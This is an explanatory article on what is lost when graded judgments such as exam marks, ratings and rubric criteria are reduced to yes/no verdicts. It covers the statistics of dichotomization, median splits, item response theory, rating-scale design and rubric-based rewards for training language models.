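# What is lost when graded human judgments are turned into yes/no verdicts

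## How a graded judgment becomes a yes or a no

A graded judgment is an evaluation that has degrees, whether or not anyone writes it down as a number. For example, a teacher finds an essay fairly good, a juror thinks a defendant is probably guilty, or a reader finds an answer mostly right. Schools, courts and hospitals often replace such judgments with one of two verdicts, such as pass or fail. This is called binarization, though statisticians usually call it dichotomization. In the past few years, researchers have also begun using it to train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

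The cutoff is the point on the scale at which the verdict changes from no to yes. Sometimes the scale is explicit, as when a nurse reads blood pressure as a number before a doctor decides whether the patient is "hypertensive". Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that such labels help in the clinic and give the recognised cutoff for "overweight" as a body mass index above 25 kilograms per square metre.

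In other cases, no graded score is recorded. A marker may note only whether a pupil got a maths question right or wrong, though mathematical ability presumably comes in degrees. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, by MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, uses this example of a two-valued record with a continuous quantity underneath. The pupil's unrecorded position on the underlying scale is called a latent score. A latent score is always an assumption, though often a safe one. Some divisions do seem to be two-way from the start. The paper counts smoker and non-smoker among them, which is reasonable for many purposes, though one could also ask how many cigarettes a person smokes a day.

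### Asking, recording, combining

A graded judgment can become a yes or no at three stages: asking the rater for it, recording or analysing it, and combining several judgments into a decision.

When a form offers only yes or no, the rater's degree of judgment is never recorded, so nobody can look it up later. A jury's verdict form works this way, and so do many of the criteria that language models now write for grading other language models. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) instructs a model to "generate a list of binary (yes/no) criteria" for grading answers. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) calls for each criterion to have "clear, binary pass/fail boundaries".

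A rater may instead use a full scale, and someone else later reduces the ratings to two categories. Psychologists often do this with a median split. They put everyone who scored above the middle score on a questionnaire into a "high" group and everyone else into a "low" one, then compare the groups. Chatbot developers have done something similar. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, describes early projects in which people compared two answers on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The researchers then reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers before training on it. When the reduction happens this late, the original ratings may still exist, and an analyst can go back to them.

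Judgments can also stay graded until the final yes or no. In the clinical examination described in *Exploring the introduction of entrustment rating scales*, examiners score each item of clinical skill as 1, 0.6 or 0 and rate communication on five-point scales. They convert both results to percentages, weight clinical skill at 70% and communication at 30%, and average over all the tasks. A student needs at least 60% to pass.

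The rule for combining the parts of a judgment matters as much as the cutoff. Additive aggregation takes a weighted sum of the parts, so success on one can make up for failure on another. Under conjunctive aggregation, the whole passes only if every part does, as in a driving test that requires a pass in both the theory and the practical part.

A single decision can involve several of these conversions. For example, an examiner decides whether to tick each of thirty boxes, a clerk adds up the ticks into what looks like a graded score, and a pass mark turns that score back into a yes or a no.

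### An exam, a trial and a consultation

The pass mark is the most familiar case. Medical schools commonly test practical skill in an objective structured clinical examination, in which students perform short tasks, called stations, while examiners watch. The examination in *Development and testing of a summative video-based e-examination* had five stations on talking with patients, including one on telling someone they have cancer. Each station was worth up to 7 points, for a total of 35, and students needed 60%, or 21 points, to pass. A student with 21 points therefore gets the same verdict as one with 35, but a different verdict from one with 20.

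In a criminal trial, the graded judgment is how sure the jurors are that the defendant is guilty, which is separate from how badly the defendant behaved. A juror can be certain that someone committed a petty theft and unsure whether someone else committed a murder. The seriousness of the crime matters mostly later, when the judge passes sentence. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, jurors may convict only if the prosecution has proved its case beyond reasonable doubt, and otherwise they must acquit. They must therefore give the same verdict to a defendant they think is only probably guilty as to one they think is plainly innocent.

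The third case is a checklist, on which each item is marked done or not done. An examiner might fill one in while watching a medical student interview a patient about a low mood. In *Improving international medical students' communication skills in psychosomatic care*, the checklist covered relationship-building, conversational skills, history-taking, and the symptoms of particular illnesses, and students received one point for each item they performed. Such items can be very concrete, like "took an open body position", which was on the lists for the 35-point examination.

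Besides filling in the checklist, examiners often give a global rating, which is an expert's overall grade for a whole performance. The study of international students paired its checklist with a global rating scale for communication, on the grounds that yes/no items tend to miss qualities such as empathy.

### A language model in training

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system tries something and receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the system to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The policy is the rule the system follows in choosing what to do. A language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt.

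Lambert illustrates the loop with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The policy is a rule for switching the heater on or off at a given temperature. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. At first the heater goes on and off more or less at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, the policy learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Even this simple reward has a cutoff, so a room at 60°F gets the same 0 as a room at 30°F.

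The hard part of training a language model this way is finding a source for the reward. A program can check the model's answer to a maths problem against a known answer, but there is no such program for checking an explanation of a diagnosis or a plan for an exhibition. One remedy is to train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgments, typically choices between two answers. The reward model can then score any answer the language model produces.

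Another remedy is a rubric, a list of written criteria, usually weighted, for marking an answer. In training, the marking is usually done by a language model, called a judge. Lambert gives a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on the mysteries of the ancient world. One criterion is that the response contains exactly five distinct artifacts. Another is that it "conveys a sense of intrigue and mystery". Unlike the number of artifacts, intrigue comes in degrees, so a judge that may answer only yes or no has to decide how much is enough.

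*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to score a model's answers against a rubric. For each question in medicine or science, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria, and the model being trained produces 16 answers. In one version, the judge marks each criterion 1 or 0 for each answer, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely, and the process repeats. In another version, the judge reads the same rubric but gives each answer a single mark from 1 to 10, much as a medical examiner gives a global rating.

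The yes/no version therefore still yields a graded number, because only the judgment on each criterion is reduced to yes or no. Even that reduction is optional. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy on the estimated probability that an answer meets each criterion, without rounding it to yes or no.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that rubric-like criteria have spread beyond research papers into the training of widely used models, though developers document the practice only in part.

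### Degree, trade-off and context

In all four cases, a graded judgment can lose three qualities. The first is degree, which is how far something lies from the cutoff. MacCallum and colleagues imagine four people, A, B, C and D, in that order along a scale, with the cutoff between B and C. B is close to C and far above A, but after the cut B counts as equal to A and different from C.

Making a trade-off means deciding how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. A teacher may forgive an essay its clumsy style for the sake of a brilliant argument, but will forgive less as the style gets worse. To do that, the teacher needs to know how clumsy the style is and how brilliant the argument is, which a yes or no for each doesn't record. Weighted yes/no marks allow trade-offs, but only at fixed rates. In the weighted-sum version used by Gunjal and colleagues, an "essential" criterion counts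 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3, so an answer that misses an essential criterion can make up the loss exactly by meeting one more important criterion and one more optional one. Quite different answers can therefore get the same total, a problem that *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) starts from.

Context can change what mark an act deserves. Steady eye contact, for example, may reassure one patient and unsettle another. An examiner can allow for that more easily when forming an overall impression than when ticking a box for eye contact. Some context can be written into the items themselves. Gunjal and colleagues have a new rubric written for every question for this reason, and they found that one generic list for all questions worked less well.

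A procedure may lose one of these qualities and keep another. The pass mark of 21 points out of 35 discards degree but keeps trade-offs between stations, since a point from the history-taking station counts as much as a point from the cancer station.

### Why people binarize

The most obvious reason for turning a graded judgment into a yes or a no is that many actions have only two options. A surgeon operates or doesn't, and a university admits an applicant or doesn't. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, which gives guidance to cancer researchers, accepts that decisions require categories but insists that statistical analysis does not. Even so, researchers often use categories in their analysis too. *Categorisation of continuous exposure variables revisited* suggests that doctors who regularly make either/or decisions may find a study easier to read if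 its results come in the same form.

Verdicts are also quick to give and easy to check. A second examiner can see from a recording whether the student washed their hands, but would take longer to decide whether the student deserved a 6 or a 7 for rapport. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a case study from a coronary care unit, defends fixed cutoffs as reproducible and easy to interpret when the data contain few events. The appeal is much the same with language models. Shan and Shao call binary checklists "easy to aggregate but coarse". In *Autorubric*, a software framework for marking with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) make the judge attach a written reason to every verdict so that people can audit it, but they warn that a model's stated reasons are after-the-fact rationalisations and no substitute for human review.

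Noise in graded scores is another reason to use yes/no verdicts. Two teachers who give the same essay 61 and 67 may not really disagree about it, and both would pass it. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a language model judging on a five-point scale may give nearly everything a 3. MacCallum and colleagues dispute, on statistical grounds, a similar argument they often heard from fellow psychologists, that a questionnaire can reliably tell high from low but can't rank people precisely.

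Scientists who cut their scales before analysing them have given other reasons. In *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization*, DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci (2009) asked 66 researchers who had published such work why they did it. MacCallum and colleagues attribute the practice partly to training, since many psychologists learn to compare groups long before they learn to work with continuous measures, and partly to a wish to keep results simple for the audience. They think the most common defence is a belief that the groups are real, for example that there are anxious people and calm people, and the scores only blur the line between them. This may be true for some traits, but MacCallum and colleagues want to see evidence of the groups first, because cutting a scale in two always produces two groups, whatever the people on it are like.

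## How much information a single cutoff destroys

Suppose a medical school gives its students an exam and, a year later, asks supervisors to rate them at work. Students with higher marks tend to get better ratings, though with many exceptions. Statisticians summarise this relation with the correlation, r, which is 0 when a straight line is no help in predicting one quantity from the other and 1 when it predicts perfectly. The square of r is the share of the variance in the ratings (their spread around the average) that the marks explain. If r is 0.5, the marks explain a quarter of the variance. If the school has kept only passes and fails, those results explain less of it, and there is an exact formula for the loss when the marks follow a bell curve.

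### Cutting one scale

Rescale the marks so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. Call the cutoff c and the share of students above it p, and write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The covariance here is the sum of the passing students' marks divided by the number of all students. For a bell curve, or normal distribution, it equals φ(c), the height of the curve at the cutoff. The marks have a standard deviation of 1, and a column of ones and zeros has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). The correlation between marks and verdicts is therefore

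φ(c) / √(p(1−p)).

Each supervisor's rating is the sum of a part that the mark predicts and a remainder unrelated to the mark. The verdict depends only on the mark, so it is also unrelated to the remainder. Its correlation with the ratings is therefore r multiplied by the factor above. The same factor applies to anything else that has a straight-line relation of this kind with the marks.

*Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence* (Vargha, Rudas and colleagues, 1996) sets out this derivation for a cut at the median, where half the students pass. The curve's height there is 0.399 and the standard deviation of the verdicts is 0.5, so the factor is 0.798. Its square is 2/π, or about 0.637, so the verdicts explain about 64% of the variance that the marks explained.

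| Share above the cutoff | Cutoff, in standard deviations above the average | Factor | A correlation of 0.5 becomes | Explained variance that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The loss grows as the cutoff moves away from the middle, because more students share one verdict. When 95% of students pass an exam, the pass/fail results keep less than a quarter of the marks' power to explain anything else. The loss is the same when only 5% pass.

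When r is 0.5, a median cut reduces the explained variance from 0.25 to 0.159. The sample needed to detect a correlation is roughly proportional to 1/r², so the school would need about 1.57 times as many students (0.25/0.159) to establish the link from verdicts as from marks.

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, expressed the loss as a reduction in sample size. A study of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 with the usual test. After a median cut, the chance falls to 57%, the same as for a study of 50 people using the full scale, so the cut is equivalent to losing 30 of the 80 people, or 38%. A cut one standard deviation from the average loses about 55%. The paper's abstract gives theShare of explained variance that remains after a median cut as .647, but the correct figure is .637, as calculated in the body. Other writers put the loss from a median cut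 at 36% or "a third of the data" because the exact number depends slightly on the test and on rounding.

These figures assume a bell curve, and the loss can be smaller or larger when scores don't follow one. Cohen thought the multiplying factors might be 1% to 15% higher in real data, which would make the loss smaller. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) reports that a median cut keeps only 48% of the information when scores follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. A median cut puts everyone in that tail into the same group as people just above the middle.

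A cutoff loses nothing only when the relation between two variables is a step and the cutoff falls exactly at that step. Evans (2024), in *Dichotomisation (1)*, gives the example of a thermostat. Dividing room temperatures at the thermostat's setting preserves their whole relation to whether the heating is on, but dividing them anywhere else badly understates it. Evans thinks such steps "simply don't happen" in psychotherapy research.

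Cohen points out that a cutoff adds its own error to any error already in the scores, so even noisy scores lose information when they are cut. If careless marking has reduced a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.4, a median cut reduces it further, to 0.32.

This holds on average, but a single small study can come out differently. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 50 people from a population with a true correlation of 0.30. In 2,430 of them, the correlation went up after a median cut, by chance. With 300 people per sample, it went up in 434. A stronger result after cutting is therefore very little evidence that the cut was a good idea, and a researcher who tries the analysis both ways has two chances of a publishable result.

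### Cutting both scales

The supervisors might also reduce their ratings to "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory". Cohen assumed that a second median cut would multiply the correlation by 0.798 again, leaving 0.637r, a loss equivalent to discarding 60% of the cases. Vargha and colleagues showed that this is a mistake, which goes back to a 1940 textbook, by considering two sets of scores that agree perfectly. Everyone above the median on one is also above the median on the other, so the correlation after both cuts is still 1, whereas Cohen's rule gives 0.637.

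The right formula comes from counting how often people land on the same side of both medians. Score each verdict as 1 or −1. The product of a person's two scores is 1 if the verdicts agree and −1 if they don't, so the correlation is the share of people whose verdicts agree minus the share whose verdicts differ. For two normal variables the share in agreement is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians, and the correlation after both cuts is

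(2/π) · arcsin(r).

When r is 0.5, two thirds of the students get matching verdicts and one third don't, and the correlation drops to 1/3.

At the modest correlations common in psychology, the correction hardly matters. A correlation of 0.3 falls to 0.194 by the correct formula and 0.191 by Cohen's rule, so Cohen's 60% is still a fair estimate. At 0.9, the correct formula gives 0.713 and Cohen's rule gives 0.573. Evans's simulation of 5,000 cases shows a similar gap. A correlation of 0.844 fell to 0.673 with one variable cut and 0.634 with both cut, where Cohen's rule would have predicted about 0.54.

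### How two cut predictors create a false effect

Maxwell and Delaney showed in 1993 that when a study has two related predictors, an effect that appears after cutting may not be real. Researchers therefore can't treat cutting as the cautious choice on the assumption that any effect that shows up despite the lost information is real.

MacCallum and colleagues constructed a set of 100 cases to illustrate the problem. Their variables were abstract, but suppose the outcome is an exam mark and the predictors are hours of study and visits to the library. Hours correlate 0.70 with marks, visits correlate 0.35 with marks, and hours and visits correlate 0.50 with each other. Since 0.35 = 0.70 × 0.50, library visits predict marks only because students who visit more also study more. An analysis that uses the full scales therefore gives visits a weight of zero. When MacCallum and colleagues cut both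 predictors at their medians and ran the usual comparison of groups, the second predictor (library visits in this example) had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.02).

The false effect appears because students in the "high hours" group still differ in how long they studied. Within that group, frequent library visitors tend to have studied longer, and they get better marks. The analysis no longer contains their exact hours, so the benefit of the extra study looks like an effect of library visits.

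Vargha and colleagues found that cutting only one predictor can be worse than cutting both. The correlation between visits and marks should be zero after controlling for hours. By their formulas, it is about 0.12 if both predictors are cut and about 0.17 if only hours are cut. If only visits are cut, it stays at zero because the analysis can still control for the exact hours.

Recruiting more students can make up for a weakened correlation, but it would only make this false effect look more certain. The same problem can arise in medicine when researchers try to adjust for a nuisance factor such as age. Altman and Royston warn that a substantial part of age's influence may remain in the results if researchers record patients only as "older" or "younger". Readers could then mistake that influence for an effect of something else.

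### Bilirubin and survival

Altman and Royston give a medical example of how much information a cutoff can lose. It concerns primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, and bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver is failing. The data come from a trial that enrolled 248 patients between 1971 and 1977 and followed them until 1983. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei had usable records for 207 of them, of whom 105 died. A carefully developed survival model that kept bilirubin as a continuous measurement explained 31% more of the variability in the data than a model that split it at the median.

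Some of that advantage came from choosing the right curve. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei found that a straight line for bilirubin fitted poorly, whereas the logarithm of bilirubin fitted well. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 20 to 40 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 200. They could find this out because they kept the full scale. Two groups give only two averages, and any two points lie on a straight line, so a curve can't be detected. If both very low and very high values were dangerous, a median cut could show no difference in risk at all.

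### What a third, fourth or fifth group restores

A school that doesn't want to keep exact marks could still sort students into more than two groups. Cox (1957), in *Note on Grouping*, asked where to put the boundaries so that a given number of groups retains as much information as possible. Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, notes that Cox's measure of loss is proportional to the variance within the groups. If every student's mark is replaced by their group's average, only the variance between those averages survives. With a median cut, the two averages are 0.798 standard deviations above and below the middle, so the share of variance that survives is 0.798², the familiar 0.637.

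For a normal variable, the best boundaries give these results:

| Number of groups | Share of information kept |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.92 |

Adding a third group recovers almost half of the information that the median cut lost. The boundaries between groups don't have to be exact. The best three-way division puts about 27% of people at each end and 46% in the middle, but three equal groups still keep 0.79 of the information. These figures assume that people are sorted correctly, as when a computer sorts exam marks. Human raters given five categories may sort less accurately.

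A related method drops the middle of the scale and compares the top third with the bottom third. In *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variables is a bad idea*, Gelman defends this as a way of presenting results, though he prefers to use the continuous data for analysis. Writing about American elections, he wanted to say how many percentage points more likely richer people are to vote Republican, without asking readers to interpret a regression coefficient. McClelland, whose objections the post reproduces, agrees that this beats a median split. He thinks Gelman overstated its efficiency where correlations are strong, but calls the difference trivial for correlations below 0.5. His more serious objection is that false effects return when an analyst treats two related predictors this way. In one of his examples, a predictor with no effect received a weight of 0.11,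 while the only predictor with a real effect received 0.96.

### The dispute over median splits

By 2015 most methodologists had turned against median splits. Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) defended the practice in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split*. They repeat the familiar argument that many researchers think in terms of groups and find them easier to explain. They also argue that researchers can make up for the lost power by recruiting more people, and that a study that misses a real effect does the scientific record no harm because it will probably go unpublished.

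Iacobucci and colleagues also thought the warning about false effects rested on an unusual example. Maxwell and Delaney had illustrated it with an invented data set of 16 cases in which one predictor correlated 0.996 with the outcome. Iacobucci and colleagues therefore simulated 375 combinations of sample size and correlation that were more typical, 10,000 times each, splitting one of two predictors into high and low. When the predictors were unrelated, the split had no effect on the other predictor's weight. When they correlated at 0.5, the other predictor's average weight rose from 0.199 to 0.242.

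A second simulation copied a common experiment in which researchers randomly assign people to one of two conditions and also split them by a questionnaire score. Random assignment keeps the condition unrelated to the score, and no false effects appeared. Iacobucci and colleagues therefore recommend a median split only for researchers who are interested in groups and whose predictors are uncorrelated. They write that a median split is then "not one iota less appropriate than" a continuous variable.

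The argument is right that a single median split alongside a randomly assigned condition shouldn't create false effects, and the critics' mathematics gives the same result. But it doesn't follow that nothing is lost. In the defenders' own first simulation, with unrelated predictors, the cut reduced the weight of the split variable from 0.300 to 0.240, as Cohen's factor predicts. The second simulation analysed only the split version of the questionnaire score, so it couldn't show that the full scale would have done no better. The rise from 0.199 to 0.242 also inflates the weight by about a fifth, which isn't obviously negligible. The objection to cutting related predictors doesn't depend on those 16 invented cases, because Vargha and colleagues derived it algebraically, and the example from MacCallum and colleagues uses quite ordinary correlations.

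Missing real effects also raises the share of published findings that are false. Suppose researchers test 100 true hypotheses and 100 false ones, and 5 of the false ones pass by luck. With Cohen's 78% chance of detecting a real effect, they publish 78 true findings and 5 false ones. After a median cut, they publish 57 true findings and the same 5 false ones, so the false share rises from 6% to 8%. The increase is modest, but the only benefit of the cut is a simpler analysis.

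A rebuttal, *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015), disputes the conceptual arguments and reports technical errors in the simulations. McClelland's letter to Gelman addresses the point about communication. A researcher can fit a model to the full scale, then report the difference between the predicted outcomes for the average person in the top half and the average person in the bottom half. Readers get the same plain comparison of high and low, with a more precise estimate.

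Some of the people who commented on Gelman's post were unconvinced. One argued that a difference between 4.2 and 4.3 miles has a definite meaning, but the same difference on an empathy questionnaire may not. That is a reason to distrust the spacing of the scale, but it doesn't show that everyone above the median is alike. Another commenter had a better argument. A research team wanted to know whether an electrical signal in the body came before a physical movement, and the software that estimated the two starting times occasionally produced wildly wrong values. The commenter advised them to record only which came first. That would still answer their question, and a wrong starting time could then spoil at most one yes or no, instead of distorting the average for the whole study.

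## Asking raters for yes or no, or for a point on a scale

The information lost by offering raters only yes or no depends on how much a single answer reveals about the latent score and on whether people can use a finer scale consistently. Researchers can use item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of educational testing, to calculate how much an answer reveals, but they need experiments to find out whether people use the extra options well.

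### What one answer reveals

Suppose a company asks its staff "Do you enjoy your work?" and accepts only yes or no. Each person has a latent score for enjoyment, θ, on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People who enjoy their work more are more likely to answer yes, but mood and the reading of the question matter too, so the theory predicts a probability. In its two-parameter model,

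P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The number b, called the question's difficulty, is its cutoff, the point on the scale where a person is equally likely to answer yes or no. The number a, called its discrimination, sets how steeply the probability of a yes rises around the cutoff. If b is 0 and a is 2, the average person answers yes half the time, and someone one standard deviation above average answers yes 88% of the time. The word "difficulty" comes from exams, where "yes" means a correct answer and a hard question has a high b.

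Yazdani and colleagues apply a close variant of this model to rubrics, replacing the person with a language model's answer and the question with a criterion. They assume that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. They also assume that, among answers of equal quality, meeting one criterion doesn't make an answer more or less likely to meet another, which is doubtful when two criteria overlap.

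Item information measures how well a question separates people with slightly different scores. For a yes/no question it is

I(θ) = a² · P · (1 − P).

Information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of an estimate of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. P(1 − P) is largest at the cutoff, where P is one half. Far above the cutoff, nearly everyone answers yes, so the answer hardly distinguishes one person from another.

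In 1969 the psychologist Fumiko Samejima extended the theory to ordered answers with the graded response model. If the company offers "not at all", "a little", "fairly" and "very much", the model separates these four options with three cutoffs on one scale. The probability of choosing a given option or a higher one follows the same curve as before, with a separate b for each cutoff and one shared a. The probability of "fairly" is the probability of "fairly or higher" minus the probability of "very much". To get the information, one takes the rate at which each option's probability changes with θ, squares it, divides by that probability, and adds the results across options.

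In this example, a is 2 and the three cutoffs are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. Merging the bottom two options into one and the top two into another gives the yes/no question with its cutoff at 0, so the two questions are easy to compare.

| Person's position, in standard deviations above average | Information from yes/no | Information from four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
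| 3 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

For the average employee, the four-point question gives only 9% more information than a yes/no question. For someone two standard deviations above average, it gives as much information as eleven yes/no questions with the same cutoff.

Spreading the cutoffs out would work better, with one question that almost everyone answers yes to and another that only enthusiasts do. Exams made entirely of right-or-wrong questions measure well for this reason, as long as they mix easy questions with hard ones. Yazdani and colleagues use the same idea to reduce the number of criteria a judge has to check. Their method repeatedly picks the criterion that should be most informative about the answers being judged, given the verdicts so far. The judge skipped 21% of the criteria, and the resulting training signals still correlated at 0.95 with those from the full rubric.

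The table assumes that people answer just as carefully when they have more options. If having four options lowered a from 2 to 1.5, the four-point question would give 0.65 at the average, less than the yes/no question. Two standard deviations from the average, it would still give 0.50, about seven times as much as the yes/no question. So a yes/no question can be the better choice when everyone who matters is close to the cutoff and the finer scale confuses people.

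### Shops and restaurants on eleven scales

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) tested how people cope with more options. They asked 149 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Leicester, to think of a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person gave it an overall mark from 0 to 100, then rated five aspects of its service, such as promptness and cleanliness, on each of eleven scales in random order. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 points, and the other had 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of the participants filled in the questionnaire again.

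In the table below, repeatability is the correlation between the two sessions. Validity is the correlation between a person's combined rating of the five aspects and the overall mark. The last two columns give the respondents' opinions of each scale, out of 100.

| Points on the scale | Repeatability | Validity | Quick to use | Let me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 87 | 18 |
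| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 87 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 86 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 84 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 71 | 79 |

Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 points, though they accept that a shorter scale may suit people in a hurry. They call scales with two to four points "clearly and unambiguously" the worst. The evidence on repeatability supports this fairly well, since the two-point scale was significantly less repeatable than every scale with 6 to 10 points. The evidence on validity is weaker, because none of the differences was statistically significant. The overall mark came from the same questionnaire and used a 0–100 scale, which may have favoured the longer scales.

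The two-point scale lost surprisingly little validity. A single cut at the median multiplies a correlation by about 0.80, but the two-point scale kept 93% of the validity (0.83 against 0.89). A likely reason is that the researchers added up five answers. Five two-point answers give six possible totals, so the sum recovered some of the gradation that each answer lacked.

People still strongly disliked using the two-point scale to express themselves. The wording may have contributed, because every scale ran from "very poor" to "very good". On the two-point scale, a diner who found the service decent had to circle a number next to one of those extremes. A plain "Were you satisfied?" might have annoyed people less.

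Other studies disagree about the best number of options. Preston and Colman cite 1971 work by Matell and Jacoby, who found that two or three could be enough. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, put the minimum at four and found little gain beyond seven. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few options, much as it comes from the first few groups when a statistician sorts exact scores into groups.

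### What a 3 means

The strongest reason to distrust a finer scale is that two people may use it differently. Two employees may enjoy their work equally, but one gives 5s readily while the other never goes above 4. If the company compares their answers, it is partly measuring how they use the scale. Other people avoid the ends of a scale or choose them most of the time. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. A yes/no question removes these differences, since both employees answer yes, but it doesn't remove acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire suggests.

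The middle of a scale is especially hard to interpret, because a 3 out of 5 can mean "average", "good in some ways and bad in others", "I don't know" or "I don't care". Viswanathan and Sudman (1992) argue in *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Response* that designers should offer only as many options as respondents find meaningful, instead of seeking the finest possible distinctions.

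Language models can misread a middle point too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the toxicity of sentences on several scales and compared the models' ratings with human ratings from 1 to 7. On a scale from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models took 0 to mean "neutral", though here it meant moderate toxicity. Longer instructions that explained each score reduced the error.

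Exact agreement between raters nearly always falls as a scale gains points, because there are more ways to differ slightly, so agreement figures can exaggerate how much more raters disagree on a finer scale. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how language models use long-term memories about users, had three judges mark 30 samples. They agreed exactly on 40% of the samples with a five-point scale and on 13% with a ten-point one, but the spread between their marks, as a share of the scale's length, rose only from 0.073 to 0.088. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write software specifications, compared two and three options on 39,698 marks. Pairs of judgments agreed 94% of the time on whether an answer met a criterion, and 92% when judges also had to separate answers that contradicted the criterion from those that merely missed it.

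Yes/no questions have a similar problem, because people may put the cutoff in different places. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked the same ten models whether answers to difficult exam questions were correct, the models were right 96.5% of the time on average. But the share of a model's errors that came from accepting a wrong answer, rather than rejecting a right one, differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. Someone who doesn't know the right answers can't detect this difference in strictness from a yes or no.

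### When both answers are defensible

Sometimes a rater could reasonably answer either yes or no. Suppose a moderator must decide whether the comment "you people never learn" is toxic. It might be a joke between football fans or an insult to an ethnic group, and the moderator can't see the rest of the conversation. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such cases in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, and in later versions of the work they call the problem rating indeterminacy. A finer scale wouldn't necessarily help, because a 3 out of 5 for this comment would look the same as a 3 for a comment that everybody finds mildly rude.

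The framework separates what a rater believes from what the form records. A rater's response set contains every option the rater considers reasonable. For a yes/no question, the set can be only yes, only no, or both. A forced-choice form has only two boxes for these three sets, so groups of raters with quite different views can produce identical results. Carelessness may also change the set before the rater answers, and a rater who accepts both options still has to pick one.

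Suppose ten moderators must each choose one label for a comment, and four choose "toxic" while six choose "not toxic". If 30% of people who choose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", which can't be determined from the forced choices, then the expected share who find "toxic" reasonable is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58%. A platform that removes comments when at least half of its moderators accept "toxic" would keep this comment if it counted only the forced choices, but remove it if it counted everyone who finds "toxic" reasonable.

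Guerdan and colleagues suggest two remedies. The simpler one is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The other is to let raters mark every acceptable answer. For each item, researchers can then compare the share of raters who accept an option with the share of repeated runs in which the judge accepts it.

This matters when developers choose a language model to replace human raters, because they usually pick the one whose single answers best match people's. A person and a model may both consider yes and no reasonable, but count as disagreeing because they chose different answers. Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, including the fluency of summaries and the toxicity of comments. They asked each model both kinds of question ten times per item, and found that models differed widely in which answer they chose when they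 considered both reasonable. On fluency, the chance that a model that chose the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

The researchers then chose judges by various measures of agreement and tested the winners on two practical tasks, filtering content and estimating how common a property was. On fluency, one standard measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers nine commercial models and reports that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets.

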